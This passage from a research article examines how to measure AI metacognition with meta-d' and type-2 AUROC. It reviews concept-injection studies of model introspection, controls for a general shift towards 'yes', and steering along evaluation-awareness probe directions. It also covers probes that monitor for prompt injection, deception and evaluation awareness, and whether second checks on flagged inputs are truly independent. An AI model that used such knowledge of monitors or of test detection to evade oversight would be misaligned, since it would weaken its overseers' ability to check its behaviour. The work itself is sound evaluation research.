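DeepSeek's ratio hardly changes across the tasks, but its type-2 AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.57, which could be mistaken for a collapse in self-knowledge. Across all nine rows, type-2 AUROC has a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. Type-2 AUROC and the ratio can also rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher type-2 AUROC than Mistral on spoken or written sentences, but a lower ratio.

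### What meta-d' adds for a probe

An evaluator can use the distance between a probe's score and the threshold as a measure of confidence, since the probe doesn't report its own. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, the probe then matches the ideal observer used to define meta-d'. Its meta-d' equals its d', so the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 1 however well or poorly the probe separates the classes. This follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment.

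A meta-d'/d' ratio clearly different from 1 therefore means the scores don't form two equal bell curves. For example, suppose non-cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cases have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is 1. Then d' is 1.7. If a score counts as confident when it is more than 1 away from the threshold, meta-d' is about 2.5 for the flagged inputs alone and about 1.0 for the unflagged ones. These values differ because the wider curve puts many cases far above the threshold and some far below it. A z-ROC plot shows more directly that the curves aren't equal, so computing meta-d' from a probe's own scores adds little.

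Meta-d' is more useful if the confidence comes from another source, such as the model's self-report or a second probe. Suppose one probe with a d' of 2 makes the decisions, a second probe with the same d' makes independent errors, and an operator is confident in a decision whenever the two agree. The decisions are right 97% of the time when the probes agree and 50% when they don't. Meta-d' is then about 3.2, or 1.6 times d', which is possible only because the second probe has information the first lacks. If both probes made the same errors, they would always agree, and their agreement would carry no information. The ratio of meta-d' to d' could therefore test whether a second check on flagged inputs is as independent as its designers assume.

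No published study of a probe for prompt injection, deception or evaluation awareness appears to have reported meta-d'. The closest work is *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026), which studies predictive coding networks, a different kind of neural network. It uses the type-2 AUROC to test whether an energy-based confidence signal adds anything to the network's ordinary output probabilities, and concludes that it does not.

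Estimating meta-d' also requires a test set on which the probe makes many errors, and good probes make few. With a d' of 3 and a neutral threshold, a probe would be wrong on about 22 of the 332 runs in the *AgentDecept* test set. Servajean and Servajean doubled the number of trials on their easiest task for this reason.

### When there is no yes-or-no decision

Meta-d' assumes that a judge chooses between two answers. When a model answers an open question, such as who wrote a novel, there is no d' to divide meta-d' by. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally calculated ratios for such questions by treating correct answers as cases and confidence as the response. A later version withdrew them because this method computes d' and meta-d' from the same table of correctness against confidence, which forces the ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models closely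 followed the slopes of their z-ROC lines (rank correlation 0.95). The derivation for probes predicts this kind of result, since a probe's scores supply both the decision and the confidence.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) seems open to the same objection, because it calculates both d' and meta-d' by applying a threshold to the stated confidence. It reports meta-d'/d' ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2 on exam questions, maths problems and common misconceptions. Its counts of the confidence ratings don't depend on the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 in 68% of cases, and only 79% of those answers were right. Ratings this coarse limit what any type-2 measure can detect, so an evaluator should check their distribution first.

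In place of the ratio, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, and I is the part of that uncertainty that the confidence removes. Judge A would score 0.13 and judge B 0.03. Across 224,000 trials on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scores on trivia questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers would raise accuracy from 48% to 74% for Llama and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. The measure needs no yes-or-no decision, but it doesn't correct for task difficulty as the ratio is meant to. It ranked the four models in the same order as the type-2 AUROC.

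Wrong labels can change such rankings. Cacioli's first scoring program marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, because it often failed to detect a right answer inside a longer sentence. After he corrected it, Mistral's confidence dropped from the most informative among the four models to the third most informative. The apparent tendency for less accurate models to have more informative confidence also largely disappeared. Even now, 18% of the answers that the corrected program rejects are correct.

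Even for yes-or-no tasks, other factors affect the ratio more than its definition suggests. Servajean and Servajean cite several studies in which it depended partly on d' or on a general tendency to be confident. They still recommend it, citing a comparison of many such measures that found it a good default.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Researchers can check confidence ratings against whether the model's answers were right. Reports about internal states are harder to check, because researchers usually don't know what the state is. In *concept injection*, they create the state themselves by adding a vector to the model's activations, then ask it whether it notices anything. The false-alarm rate is how often the model says yes when no vector was added.

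Lindsey (2026) introduced the method on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers can inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

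Other groups have since used open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, added the vector only during an earlier turn of the conversation and removed it before asking, so the model couldn't be reacting to the vector while it was still being added. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training.

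| Study | Model | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 | 1.0 or more |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 0 of 30 | 1.4 or more |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0 of 50 | 1.1 or more |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Same, with an explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
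| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, base | 40% to 42% | 42.3% | 0.0 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | 10.8% | 0% | unknown |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 |

The lower limits use the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, which is 9.5% after 30 trials without a false alarm. Trials without an injection are essential. The base version of Gemma, for example, has a hit rate of about 40%, twice that of Claude Opus 4.1, but its false-alarm rate is just as high as its hit rate.

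The last two rows could reflect a large gain in ability or only a change of threshold, with no change in sensitivity. Detections rose by 53 percentage points when *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. The paper describes the ability as underelicited, meaning that the model has it but seldom shows it. However, with a d' of 1.8, a threshold strict enough to give 10.8% hits would give only about 0.1% false alarms, which most experiments would record as zero. Post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and removing the refusal direction may simply make them readier to say "yes".

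Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a document explaining how information about earlier activations could reach a later answer. Hits rose by 40 percentage points and false alarms by less than one, so the document did more than move a threshold. But its effect depends on the model. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is below chance.

### Checking for a general push towards "yes"

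Trials without an injected vector reveal a model that always answers "yes", but they can't show whether the injection itself makes the model answer "yes" to everything. To test for that, researchers inject the same vector and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is "no".

Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to such questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) did find a shift towards "yes" on Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring the margin between "yes" and "no" instead of the answers. In one setting, the injection raised the margin by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes".

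*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.999 between the margins for the detection question and those for the question of whether 1+1=3, but concludes that the model is genuinely sensitive to the injection. The correlation is evidence against that conclusion. If the same thing shifts the answers about both injected thoughts and arithmetic, the answer about injected thoughts isn't evidence of introspection. *Introspection or confusion?* describes matching patterns for the two kinds of question in Mistral 22B and several smaller models.

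Counting answers to control questions can miss a push of this kind. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of 4.4 in the log-odds of "yes". If the model started with a 0.001% chance of saying "yes" to an obvious falsehood, the same increase would raise that chance to only 0.08%. The change of less than 0.2 percentage points on their factual controls therefore does not rule out an equally strong push. Answers to questions on which the model was less certain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

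Two of their other results are harder to explain as a general push. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It correctly chose "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread".

The wording of the control question matters too. Lederman and Mahowald saw little general bias on plain factual questions, so they wrote controls that resembled the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At layer 30, where this problem was smaller, 29% of its coherent responses at one injection strength reported that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

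| What counts as a false alarm | Rate | d' at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on an untouched trial | 0 of 30 | 2.2 |
| "Yes" to the question about the cow, with injection | 16% | 1.1 |
| "Yes" to the question about hands, with injection | 29% | 0.7 |

These values are approximate because the hit rate of 54% averages over five strengths and the first d' uses the loglinear correction. Sensitivity stays above zero against every control, as Lederman and Mahowald also conclude, but it falls by up to two thirds when the control shares both the injection and the style of the question.

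### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Correct guesses also came later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped adding the concept's vector as the model began to reply, detection hardly changed at most layers, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. This suggests that the continuing injection pushes the model towards the word, rather than the model reading the word off its earlier state.

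A model's ability to pick the injected concept from a list of nine need not contradict this account, because an injected vector for "death" makes the word "death" more likely in any answer, including a choice from a list. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection to the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose evidence shows that information about the concept survives in the model, but not that the model recognises it as injected.

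*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection and naming to largely different parts of the network, which supports treating them as separate abilities. It also gives a reason to doubt that detection is only a push along a single "yes" direction. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the two concept vectors and when they subtracted it. An anomaly detector would respond in both cases, whereas a push along one direction could produce a "yes" in only one of them.

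*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tests the anomaly account in a different way. Its models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input text, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. This would limit what an operator can learn from a model's self-reports. A model might report that something is wrong after reading either an email containing a prompt injection or a badly formatted one.

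Some models' self-reports are no better than chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and untouched trials on two of the models, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007. Linear probes on the activations of those two models detected the alteration with 96% and 75% accuracy. After fine-tuning on this task, one of the models classified all 200 test trials correctly, so the method can detect accurate reports. The result doesn't contradict the positive findings from other models, because these alterations weren't meaningful concepts and most of the models that succeeded were much larger.

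Qwen2.5-7B, one of Ferrara's models, had some type-2 sensitivity despite a type-1 d' of 0. On every trial with a usable answer, it said that nothing had changed, so it was right on all the untouched trials and wrong on all the altered ones. Its stated confidence was lower on the altered trials, with an AUROC of 0.647. An evaluator who recorded only the answers would have missed this weak signal. The ratio of meta-d' to d' is undefined because d' is zero.

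### Control trials for steering along a probe's direction

Steering a model along a probe's direction is concept injection with a different vector, so the same alternative explanations apply. If a model says "yes" more often to "Is this a test?" after steering along an evaluation-awareness direction, the direction may represent tests, or it may push every answer towards "yes". The steering may also disturb the model enough to make it report that something is unusual, which it could easily express as a suspicion of being tested. A convincing experiment therefore includes several kinds of control:

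1. The same prompts without steering, which give the false-alarm rate.
2. Unrelated questions with the same steering, including some on which the model is uncertain, with the margins recorded as well as the answers.
3. A reversed question, such as "Is this a real user?", to which a model that suspects a test should answer "no".
4. Random directions, and directions computed in the same way from prompts on another subject.
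5. The same direction subtracted instead of added.

Researchers commonly compare a probe's direction with a random vector of the same length, but Ferrara points out that the random vector usually disturbs a model less, which makes the probe's direction look special. He adjusts the random vector until it changes the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount as the probe's direction. The two changes matched to within about 1% on one model, but the random vector's was 40% too large on another, so researchers need to check the match.

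Testing the effect of subtracting the direction as well as adding it helps to separate the direction's specific effect from general disturbance. Let e be the part of the effect that reverses when the direction's sign is flipped, and g the part that doesn't. Adding the direction changes the log-odds of the behaviour by e + g, and subtracting it changes them by −e + g. Half the difference between the two changes is e, and half their sum is g.

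In Donnelly and colleagues' steering experiment, adding an evaluation direction raised the log-odds of the section sign by 2.6, and subtracting it lowered them by 3.3. If both changes used the same strength, the part of the effect that reverses with the direction's sign (e) is 2.9 and the part that doesn't (g) is −0.3, so general disturbance accounts for little of the effect. The direction could still represent exam-like format instead of awareness, and reversing its sign can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would need a direction built from prompts that differ in format but have nothing to do with testing.
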